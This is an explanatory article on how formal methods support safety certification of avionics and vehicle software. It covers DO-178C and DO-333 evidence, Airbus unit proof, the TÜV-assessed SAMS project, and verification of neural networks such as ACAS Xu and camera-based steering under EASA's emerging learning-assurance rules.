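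Moy and Ledinot (2013) reported in *Testing or Formal Verification* that nobody had attributed a fatality to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. But projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Rushby (2011) warned in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that aircraft systems increasingly interact, which makes certification harder.

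The record also covers only implementation. Joyce (2011) stresses in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that DO-178B is not a safety standard. The safety requirements come from a separate process, and DO-178B addresses verification but not validation. If the system requirements specify an unsafe distance between a drone and other aircraft, software that keeps exactly that distance can still meet every objective.

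### What a proof may replace

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method", and the manufacturer had to persuade the authority that they were acceptable. Airbus did this for the A380, though according to Joyce it was apparently not easy. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, now sets out what evidence the manufacturer should provide.

A proof can replace reviews by showing that high-level requirements comply with system requirements, that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones, or that source code complies with both the low-level requirements and the architecture. It can also show that requirements are consistent and that programs sharing a computer cannot interfere with each other. Proof can also replace unit tests, which check individual functions against the low-level requirements, and the coverage analysis that goes with them. Developers can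 choose how much of this to do by proof, but Joyce notes that some testing is always necessary.

DO-333 covers three kinds of analysis: model checking, abstract interpretation, and deductive methods such as theorem proving. Abstract interpretation calculates a range that includes every value a variable could take. If the range for an index is 0 to 9, the program cannot use that index to read past the end of a ten-item list.

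Whichever family they choose, developers have to justify four things:

- The notation has mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
- The method is sound, so it never reports that a property is true when it might be false. (False alarms are allowed.)
- Every assumption is stated and justified, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.
- The formal model is a "conservative representation", which means that whatever is true of the model is also true of the thing it stands for.

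Joyce illustrates the last condition with a power switch that has three inputs. Input x turns the power on, z turns it off, and y can also turn it on. An engineer might simplify the model by deleting y, but then the power stays off after z until the next x, which is false of the real switch. A conservative model would also leave out y but let the power come on at any time after z. Fewer properties can be proved from this model, but all of them hold for the real switch.

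Joyce was unsure what an authority would accept as evidence that a method is sound or that a model is conservative. DO-333 doesn't settle this because its drafters wanted it to suit every established approach.

### One objective and the evidence for it

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* show how formal methods can produce evidence for certification. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller, of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. NASA notes that the studies do not represent a complete certification effort.

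Model checking can meet, for example, the objective that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones. In his 2012 presentation, Cofer worked through the evidence for this objective for software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. The engineers wrote the high-level requirements first as English "shall" sentences and then as formulas in a temporal logic. The low-level requirements were diagrams in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, and the engineers translated them into a formal model. A model checker compared the formulas with this model, covering 563 properties in five subsystems, and the work uncovered 98 errors.

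To count the proof towards certification, the developers would have to define the logic and the translation, cite published proofs that the checking algorithms are sound, and justify their assumptions. Independent reviewers compared each formula with its English sentence, since the model checker could not detect a mistranslation. The developers would also have to qualify the tool. Another program generated the source code from the diagrams, and this code still went through conventional tests. The proof would therefore replace the review of one set of requirements against another, but none of the later checks.

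### A contract for one function

Deductive verification works on the source code itself, one function at a time. Suppose a function calculates how many metres a car needs to stop. Its inputs are the speed v, in whole metres per second, and the braking rate b, in whole metres per second squared. The contract and the code are:

```
requires  0 ≤ v ≤ 100  and  1 ≤ b ≤ 10
ensures   2·b·result ≥ v²

result = (v·v) / (2·b) + 1
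```

The "requires" line is the precondition. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which means the result is at least the true stopping distance, v²/(2b). Whole-number division drops the remainder, so the programmer added 1.

The tool works backwards. It replaces "result" in the postcondition with the expression that the code calculates, and then has to prove that the precondition implies the outcome. This gives the proof obligation

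(0 ≤ v ≤ 100 ∧ 1 ≤ b ≤ 10) → 2b·(⌊v²/(2b)⌋ + 1) ≥ v²

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The obligation is true because any number rounded down, plus one, is larger than the number itself. Without the "+ 1" it would be false. At v = 5 and b = 4 the car needs 3.125 metres, but the function would return 3. A tester who tried only speeds of 4, 8 and 12 with this braking rate would miss the error, because there the division leaves no remainder.

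The tool also generates obligations about runtime errors. The divisor must not be zero, which follows from b ≥ 1. On a processor with 16-bit numbers, v·v must not exceed 32,767, and it is at most 10,000 here. If a colleague switched to centimetres per second and raised the speed limit in the precondition to match, v·v could reach 100 million and the proof would fail.

Any code that calls the function must in turn be proved to meet the precondition. This lets the tool verify each function separately, which keeps the proofs small. But a function that always returned 10,000 metres would satisfy the contract, so the engineer should add an upper limit. The contract also doesn't cover a road so icy that the car can brake at only half a metre per second squared, because no permitted value of b is correct there.

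SPARK does this kind of verification for Ada programs, and Frama-C does it for C. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) traces their use to the 1990s, when Lockheed Martin used SPARK for control software on the C-130J military transport. Airbus used Caveat, the predecessor of Frama-C, on the A380.

Airbus calls its method unit proof because it replaces unit tests. Engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts during design, then write the C code and use a tool to try to prove that each function fulfils its contract. Airbus has used this method for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M, all of which carry pilots. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, partly because the tool can repeat the proofs after a change.

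Dassault Aviation experimented with Frama-C on flight control software for its Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs cannot violate a few hundred assertions in the code. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions and deductive verification proved the rest. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and then saved about a person-month on each release. The saving was relative to analysis by hand, since Dassault had never checked these assertions by testing.

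### Coverage without tests

If nobody runs unit tests, nobody can measure which statements they reached. DO-333 therefore asks for four other activities.

| Activity | What the developers must show | How Airbus shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has been verified, and every assumption is justified | The tool proves each property for all permitted inputs, and engineers verify the assumptions |
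| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output | The tool checks that each contract covers all inputs, and engineers check by hand that it fixes every output |
| Data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs that the design allows | Engineers compare the data flow that the tool extracts from the code with the design |
| Extraneous code | No code lacks a requirement | Independent reviewers search the source for code that can never run |

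The completeness check finds a contract that omits the case where the speed is exactly zero, but it cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that no formal method can find such a requirement.

DO-333 excludes formal analysis from the search for extraneous code. A result in computability theory implies that no practical tool can find all unreachable code without raising too many false alarms to be useful. Reviewers have less to look for if the proofs are thorough, because the proofs have already shown that any code that can run affects a function's results only in ways its contract allows.

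The drafters concluded that it was practical to establish coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not by a combination of the two. A team that proves most of a component's low-level requirements and tests the rest may therefore still have to measure coverage with tests, which removes much of the saving. Joyce hoped that researchers would find a way around this restriction.

### From source code to the executable

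DO-178C requires evidence about the executable, but contracts refer to variables and functions in the source code. Engineers can analyse some properties directly on the executable, as Airbus does for a program's maximum running time and stack memory use. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, DO-333 lists both analyses as reference applications of abstract interpretation. Developers prove most other properties on the source code and then have to show that compilation preserved them.

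The most direct way to show that a proof about the source code also holds for the object code would be to qualify the compiler, but this takes so much effort that developers usually examine the compiler's output instead and rarely qualify it. They avoid language features that are hard to trace, choose compiler options that preserve the order of operations, and match the object code to the source. Airbus analyses its compiler's output this way, including the effects of the options.

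Moy, who manages the SPARK product at the software company AdaCore, proposes another method, which relies on the fact that SPARK contracts can also run as checks inside the program. The developers run their integration tests with the contracts switched on, and if the compiler has mistranslated a proved function, a contract should fail. They repeat the tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs, in case the contracts changed how the rest of the program was compiled.

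This is convenient, but it makes the result depend on testing again. Integration tests will miss a compiler error that appears at only one speed in ten thousand unless one of them uses that speed, and catching errors on rare inputs is a large part of the reason for proving the function. Moy relies on a "very high probability" of detection, but the article gives no figure for it.

Code that has been proved still needs tests on the target hardware. At Airbus, the high-level requirements are informal, so engineers test whether the integrated software meets them. They also test timing and hardware-related properties. A contract can specify the braking command that a function returns, but proving that the function meets the contract does not rule out a faulty connection between the computer and the brakes.

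### Errors in the tools

A prover with a bug could accept a false theorem, and unit tests won't catch the mistake if the proof has replaced them. Another RTCA document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. The requirements are strictest for tools that produce part of the software, such as code generators, because they can insert errors. Verification tools can only fail to detect errors, but they face stricter requirements if developers use their results to justify dropping other checks. The requirements also depend on the software level, which gives five qualification levels.

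Developers had rarely qualified formal tools, so NASA paid for trial runs between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* include a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. A parallel NASA study covered Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation tool. Both studies produced sample documents that applicants and authorities can use, but a simulated qualification does not approve a tool for real projects. Qualifying Java PathFinder would also not be enough for the Liverpool researchers' Agent JPF, which adds its own interpreter.

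According to Moy, no avionics project had publicly acknowledged using the DO-333 supplement by February 2017, five years after it took effect. He blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. The Airbus proofs on the A380 predate the supplement.

### What the assessor accepted in Bremen

The clearest case of an assessor accepting a proof about a driverless vehicle is the SAMS project, in which researchers in Bremen wrote software that keeps automated guided vehicles in factories from hitting stationary obstacles. The software calculates a safety zone, the area that the vehicle would sweep if it braked now. A laser scanner monitors the zone, and the vehicle stops if anything is inside it.

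The applicable standard was IEC 61508, which covers programmable safety systems in general and grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Collision avoidance for such vehicles typically needs SIL 2, but the team aimed for SIL 3.

The contracts for the C functions are written in the language of the theorem prover Isabelle. The main one requires that, for every braking distance and turning angle in a given range, no point of the vehicle leaves the safety zone while it brakes. It doesn't specify how the program calculates the zone. *The Importance of Being Formal* (Frese, Hausmann and colleagues, 2009) explains that a contract that closely follows the code can contain the same mistake as the code, and then the proof succeeds despite the mistake. In the paper's example, a function decides whether a point is inside the vehicle's outline, using a method that works only for convex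 shapes. If the contract restated that method, a user could enter an outline with a notch and the software would assume a smaller vehicle than the real one. A contract based on the ordinary geometrical meaning of "inside" exposes the missing condition that the outline must be convex.

The formal work also revealed that the function treated an outline of only two points as an infinitely long line, which the team had overlooked. This could be dangerous if the outline represented free space, because the vehicle would then treat the entire line as clear.

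Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012) report in *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* that TÜV Süd Rail, an accredited German assessor, issued a letter of conformance for use up to SIL 3. In the letter, TÜV stated that the development had followed the standard's process and that there were "no safety related objections against the use of SAMS software" for calculating safety zones. TÜV recognised formal proof as the central means of verification, and the team did no functional testing of the units they had proved.

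The acceptance rested on more than the Isabelle proof. The team had formally verified 29 of the 39 C functions and could check the other ten with reviews and tests. They derived the braking distance formula on paper, and TÜV reviewed the derivation. TÜV also had to be convinced that Isabelle was trustworthy. As evidence, the team cited its small logical core, which people can check by hand, and an estimated two million hours of use.

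The proof treated the computer's numbers as exact. A real processor rounds fractions and has a largest number it can store, so the team tested for both problems. They ran each calculation again at higher precision and compared the results. They set an error limit of 0.1% of the largest coordinate, or one millimetre per metre, and enlarged the safety zone by that amount. Täubig and colleagues concede that a limit found by testing is less reliable than the proof, but they considered proving one extremely difficult.

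TÜV accepted eight assumptions. Some concern physics: obstacles stand still, the vehicle keeps to the same curve as it brakes, and its brakes behave within certain bounds. Others concern measurement, such as that the true speed always lies within the range given to the software. Another, which TÜV reviewed, is that the verification tools work correctly and that the proof may treat the program's numbers as exact. The remaining two became duties for the integrator, who builds the software into a vehicle and must use a compiler that is certified or proven in use, confirm that the calculation finishes in time, and make sure that the vehicle acts on the result. A user manual, which TÜV also reviewed, lists these duties.

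TÜV's letter therefore certifies a software component but not any complete vehicle, including the team's demonstrator. It also does not establish how useful the component is. The proof shows that the safety zone is large enough but not that it is reasonably small. In simulations, the zone was up to 62% larger than necessary when the team calibrated the braking model with a single measurement, and up to 27% larger with nine.

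The work took about 30 person-months, not counting the development of the verification tool. Two experienced project managers from industry estimated that doing the job conventionally would take 12 and 87 person-months. These estimates are so far apart that they show little more than that the proof did not take an absurd amount of effort.

### A metro, a helicopter and a car

Driverless trains controlled by proved software have carried passengers since 1998, when line 14 of the Paris metro opened. Developers at Matra Transport wrote the line's safety-critical train control software with the B method. Engineers using this method begin with an abstract mathematical description and refine it in steps until it is detailed enough for a program to translate into code, in this case Ada. Each step generates proof obligations, which engineers must prove to show that the more detailed version still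 satisfies the previous one. The developers reported that later testing found no errors in the proved software.

This software is in operation and passed a public approval process under railway rules. Its task is easier than driving a car because trains run on their own tracks, platform doors keep people off the rails, and the operator controls all the other traffic. The engineers could therefore write a fairly complete specification, which Burton and colleagues think is impossible for a city street.

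The best-known flight of proved software on an unmanned aircraft was a demonstration in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to protect vehicles from hackers. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, whose mission computer ran the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4's developers had proved in Isabelle that its C code matches a formal specification. For some processors, researchers extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

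On the helicopter, seL4 kept important software apart from less trusted programs, such as the camera software. Security testers given control of the camera's compartment could not break out of it. This is good evidence that the separation works, but the kernel proof does not show that the programs in the other compartments fly the helicopter safely. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. HACMS was a research programme, and its flights did not count as civil certification.

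In cars, SPARK has been used mostly for software below the level of driving decisions. AdaCore announced in 2019 that the chip maker Nvidia would rewrite some security-critical firmware in Ada and SPARK, for embedded systems such as those in automated cars. Such firmware helps protect the computer from attack but does not determine when the car brakes. The study of Zenuity's lane-change program applied SPARK to a driving decision, but it was research and played no part in any approval.

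### A drone that stopped before integration

The most detailed recent attempt to follow DO-178C for an unmanned aircraft is also a demonstration. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues developed collision avoidance software for drones to meet Level B objectives, starting from a NASA project's requirements (*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, 2025).

The team checked the requirements with Alloy, a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size for a counterexample. It found one in which the software identified a threat but did not begin any avoidance manoeuvre. The high-level requirements did not specify when a manoeuvre should start or what to do about several threats at once. The team rewrote two requirements and added two more, and Alloy then found no counterexample. Finding these gaps before anyone had written code is probably the project's best result.

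However, the search covered at most five objects of each kind, and Alloy reported only that the assertion "may be valid". The published settings also limit whole numbers to four bits, which in Alloy means −8 to 7, so the tool could not compare realistic distances. This may explain why an apparent conflict remained in the final list. One low-level requirement accepts detection ranges only up to 3,000 metres, and another requires a range of at least 20 nautical miles, about 37,000 metres. Two more have the letters X, Y and Z in place of an update rate and accuracy limits, so nobody could test or prove them as written.

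The team used Spin to check the architecture. One property was meant to show that detecting traffic leads to a manoeuvre command. As printed, the formula has the form □p → ◇q, where p is the detection of traffic and q the command. It requires a command only if traffic is detected at every moment. If detection stops even briefly, the run satisfies the formula even if the drone never manoeuvres. The intended property would be □(p → ◇q), but that would also be questionable because it requires a manoeuvre even for traffic that poses no threat, and another requirement is to avoid unnecessary manoeuvres.

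A generator produced most of the C code from Simulink models, and the team wrote the parts that connect the subsystems. They then used ESBMC, a model checker for C programs, to look for errors such as invalid memory access and division by zero. It explored all executions for the sensor values the team had allowed and found no such errors. All 44 automated test cases also passed.

The coverage results were weaker. In the file that chooses the avoidance manoeuvre, simulated inputs exercised 62% of statements and 39% of decisions, whereas Level B requires full coverage of both or a justification of the gaps. Some of the unexercised code was support functions that the generator had added and no test had called. Zrelli and colleagues expected more specialised tests to improve the figures. The ESBMC result could not compensate for the low coverage, because software without runtime errors can still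 choose the wrong manoeuvre.

The project did not complete the integration phase, in which developers would run the whole software and test it from end to end. DO-178C relies on this phase for evidence about the target hardware, and faults in the hand-written connections would be most likely to appear there. The project's tracking tool nevertheless lists the objective "Output of software integration process is complete and correct" as 100% fulfilled. An assessor would have to ask for the evidence behind that entry.

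## Neural networks in perception and control

DO-178C requires developers to trace ordinary code back to requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and nobody can write a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Engineers use labelled examples instead and, as Burton and colleagues pointed out, still have to show that the trained network matches their intent.

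The program that runs the network is short and conventional. It simulates neurons called rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A tool such as SPARK could prove that the code does this arithmetic correctly. But whether the car brakes for a pedestrian depends on the weights, which a training algorithm set, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

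Structural coverage does not help verify neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage because every input passes through all the neurons. High coverage therefore cannot reveal missing requirements, insufficient training data or unintended behaviour, according to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023).

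Engineers can still specify parts of the behaviour, such as that a small change in the input never changes the answer, or that an output never falls when a certain input rises. For a network with numerical outputs, they can set limits around each one. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, does this for surrogate models (networks that stand in for another calculation). A tool calculates the largest amount by which any output could exceed its limits when the inputs vary within a given range, such as 5%. If that amount is zero or less, the property holds.

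### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε:  f(x′) = f(x)

or in words: every input within distance ε of x gets the same answer as x. For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change in any one pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each value can change in five ways (including not at all), so even a grey picture of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10⁷⁰ variants. Testing cannot cover them, but a calculation with ranges sometimes can.

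Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, the contrast between an object and the road, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The car brakes if y is above zero. At x = 0.7, h₁ is 1.4, h₂ is 0.4 and y is 0.5, so the car brakes. To check robustness, the tool replaces x with a range of values and calculates the resulting range for each neuron, then for y.

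| ε | Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Calculated bounds on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 | always 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 | always 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0 to 1.0 | −1.1 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

For ε = 0.1, the lower bound is above zero, which proves that the car brakes for every x in the range. For ε = 0.2, the network is also robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The lower bound of −0.3 combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.9, and no single input produces both. For ε = 0.5, the network is not robust, since y is −0.1 at x = 0.2, but the bounds alone are not enough to distinguish this real failure from the false alarm at ε = 0.2.

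One remedy is to split the range. The bounds on y are 0.1 to 0.9 both for x from 0.5 to 0.7 and for x from 0.7 to 0.9. Both halves are safe, so the network is safe for ε = 0.2. Another remedy is to keep formulas in x instead of plain numbers. Between 0.5 and 0.9 neither neuron is cut off at zero, so y = 2x − (2x − 1) − 0.5, the terms in x cancel and y is exactly 0.5. Where a neuron could be on either side of its cut-off, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines, which is the idea behind CROWN, a widely used bounding method. Exact solvers instead consider each such neuron in both states. For 300 neurons this could mean 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good solvers rule out most of them early.

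### Robust but wrong

A network that never detects a pedestrian is robust at every picture and for every ε. More realistically, a network may misclassify a woman pushing a bicycle as a road sign in every picture within ε of the original, in which case the robustness proof shows only that the error is stable.

A network that was robust at every possible picture would have to give the same answer to all of them, because any picture can be turned into any other through a series of changes smaller than ε. Engineers therefore check robustness at chosen pictures, usually from a test set that people have labelled. A proof of robustness shows that the network's answer for a chosen picture also holds for all pictures within ε of it, but does not cover pictures outside these neighbourhoods.

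The neighbourhoods also fit real disturbances badly. Fog, for example, changes most pixels a lot, but the changes are correlated. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object that if ε is large enough for the neighbourhood to include a night-time version of a picture, it also includes pictures that no camera could take. A network might fail on those pictures and still work well at night.

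### Collision avoidance networks for drones

Requirements are easier to write when the inputs have a physical meaning. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu. Its table of scores took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate an early version of the table in about three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for a weak or strong turn to either side and for "clear of conflict" (no turn). The drone follows the instruction with the lowest score.

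In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, together with ten properties for these networks. Four of them are:

| Situation | Required output |
|---|---|
| The intruder is far away and much slower than the drone | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit |
| The intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
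| The intruder is near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" has the lowest score |
| The aircraft are far apart vertically | The network never advises a strong turn |

The head-on property applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and on almost exactly the opposite heading. It also requires the drone to be flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. An engineer can read these conditions and disagree with them, but can't do that with a formula over pixels.

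Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks it was tested on. It proved the property about a distant, slow intruder for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four, after more than four days of computing in total. It also found violations of two of the ten properties. These networks were about ten times larger than those earlier solvers could handle.

Solvers have since become much faster. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 combinations of network and property, and the leading tools now solve all or nearly all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. The competition has also added far larger networks, including image classifiers. The tool α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Some entrants still return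 wrong answers, which lose them points, so verification tools still need to be qualified.

Proving all ten properties would not show that the drone avoids collisions. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to prevent a collision. The property is a reasonable check on the network, but the instructions that could prevent a collision come much earlier in the encounter.

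### From single instructions to whole encounters

Finding out whether the drone avoids collisions requires analysing the closed loop, in which each instruction changes the drone's course and therefore the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They rounded the inputs to a grid, so that the network gave one instruction for each cell, and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any safe starting position could lead to one. When they could not prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide even without rounding.

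In the model, the networks allowed collisions even with perfect sensors, a drone that obeys immediately and an intruder that flies straight. A more realistic model could only add difficulties, so the collisions are strong evidence against these particular networks. They don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, because the networks approximate an early prototype of its lookup table.

Cofer reports that he and two colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to analyse a different network, developed by Boeing. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. The team could find this only because people can write down a requirement to turn away from oncoming aircraft.

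### Steering between test cases

Ghalan and colleagues tried to bring some of this physical meaning to camera images. Their networks steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, directly from front-camera images, with no separate step for finding the lane. The car drives at a constant 20 mph on a highway and on an urban arterial road. For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each learned to imitate a larger network, which the researchers did not verify.

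They replaced the set of arbitrary pixel changes with a blend. At each point on the road, the simulator produced one clear picture and one in, say, fog, from exactly the same camera position. The pictures in between are

x(s) = clear + s·(fog − clear),  0 ≤ s ≤ 1

so the tool has to deal with one unknown, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. This is how it can handle networks so much larger than those for ACAS Xu. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated bounds for each with CROWN. With only four pieces, one bound came out 7% above the limit, the same looseness that splitting cured in the two-neuron example.

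The limit comes from the width of the lane. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. If it holds a steering error Δ (in radians) for T seconds at speed v, and its axles are L metres apart, it drifts sideways by about

v²T²Δ/(2L)

The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when the car began to leave its lane on the highway, which gives a limit of 0.84 degrees. They count a network as verified if its average change in steering from the clear pictures over the lap stays within this limit, even when s varies freely from point to point.

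| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, verified | left lane, not verified | left lane, not verified |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, verified | stayed in lane, verified | stayed in lane, verified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not verified | left lane, not verified | left lane, not verified |
| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane, not verified | stayed in lane, not verified | stayed in lane, verified |

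The calculation agrees with the simulated laps in ten of twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers chose T from laps on that road, although they report that the results there hold over a fairly wide range of T. In the two cases of disagreement, the calculation covered more fog conditions than the laps did. Fog stays the same throughout a lap, but the calculation allows it to change from thick at one point to thin at the next, and the researchers found patterns of this kind that push the average over the limit.

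The average is the weakest part of the argument. The calculation uses one picture about every 14 metres, or 133 on the arterial. A steering error of 10 degrees at five successive points would add less than 0.4 degrees to the average, but if nothing corrected it, the car would leave its lane in about half a second. Errors to the left and right also cancel out, even when they occur on different parts of the road. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a limit on the worst single picture had rejected networks that drove well. But the average is also a poor guide to how close the car comes to the edge. In low sun on the arterial, the network was verified even though it used all 0.668 metres, while at night the same network used less than half of that and was not verified.

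The paper's most interesting claim is that the method found failures between the test cases. On the arterial, the network trained only on clear pictures had an average error of 0.69 times the limit in full fog, but 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions, yet the car left its lane on every lap it drove at full strength. The errors at intermediate strengths cannot explain those failures, and the average error probably doesn't capture their cause. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, which would be the obvious test.

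It is also unclear how well the blends represent real weather. An image halfway between a sunlit road and the same road under headlights resembles a double exposure and may not look much like dusk. The researchers had tried a mathematical model of fog that reproduced the simulator's pictures fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The network could similarly react differently to the blends than to real weather. The result also uses the network's steering in clear conditions as its reference, so a network that steered badly in every condition could pass unless laps in clear conditions ruled it out.

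### Which evidence EASA expects

For aircraft, EASA calls the corresponding part of certification "learning assurance". It covers the data, the training and the finished network, and applies alongside the usual process for the surrounding software. In EASA's March 2024 concept paper, formal methods appear under only some of the objectives.

| Objective | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|
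| The data are complete and representative | Statistical analysis and expert review |
| Performance on new data stays close to performance in development | Statistical theory, checked on test data |
| The network performs well enough | A test set kept separate from the training data |
| The network meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements |
| Small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the network | Test cases across the whole ODD |
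| The network copes with adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a "promising" addition |
| Conversion for the aircraft's computer preserves the network's properties | Specific methods, such as formal ones, which EASA expects to be necessary |

Formal methods suit the last objective because the proof doesn't require a formal definition of a pedestrian. Engineers often convert a trained network to store its weights with fewer digits, which saves memory, and a tool can try to prove that the converted network's outputs stay within a set tolerance of the original's. For adverse conditions, EASA notes that formal methods seem limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using these methods to search for inputs that cause errors, which developers can add to the training data. Retraining changes the weights, so developers then have to repeat any proofs.

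The objective about new data depends on statistics because no proof about the weights can show that the training pictures resembled the places where the aircraft will fly. EASA's paper gives a standard bound on how much worse the error rate can be on new data than on the training data:

gap < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures how complicated a pattern this kind of network can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With d = 10,000, N = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the gap could be as much as 55 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks and points to bounds computed from a large test set instead. Those bounds still hold only if the test data represent real operation.

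Two projects tested how far formal methods can help. In the first, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods, with statistical support, helped check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The properties checked included monotonicity, which for a bearing might mean that more wear never lengthens the predicted life. The project provides useful evidence from a real industrial network, but that network's output only informs maintenance on the ground. *IPC Project ForMuLA* also concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

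EASA's *MLEAP*, a study by Airbus Protect and two French partners, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It rated formal methods suitable for checking the stability of a trained network and the only suitable way to establish which states a system can reach. It rated them unsuitable for checking the stability of the training algorithm, which is probably too large to analyse, and poorly suited to measuring bias. Most provable properties are local, although some networks with few inputs allow a proof over their whole input range. The study's three use cases were ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and inspecting aircraft for damage.

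### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and which EASA presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months. In September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency was working on how to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

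The 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that also covers "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. An aircraft that makes its own decisions would fall under these additions. EASA took comments on them until August.

The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on it since 2019, and it will appear as both ED-324 and ARP6983. The standard sets out a development process for networks, as DO-178C does for software. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on its draft and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page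 now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It will also go no higher than Level C, so it will exclude networks whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept networks at those levels either. A network whose errors could cause a mid-air collision would therefore need some other safeguard, such as a conventional component that takes over when the network's output is unsafe.

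Cofer is more optimistic about small networks. He thinks even Level A is possible for a network with a few numerical inputs of known range, if developers can show that it has no unintended behaviour through formal methods, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense test data. ACAS Xu is such a network. Cofer expects networks that process images, which do not fit this description, to remain a problem wherever the highest assurance is necessary.

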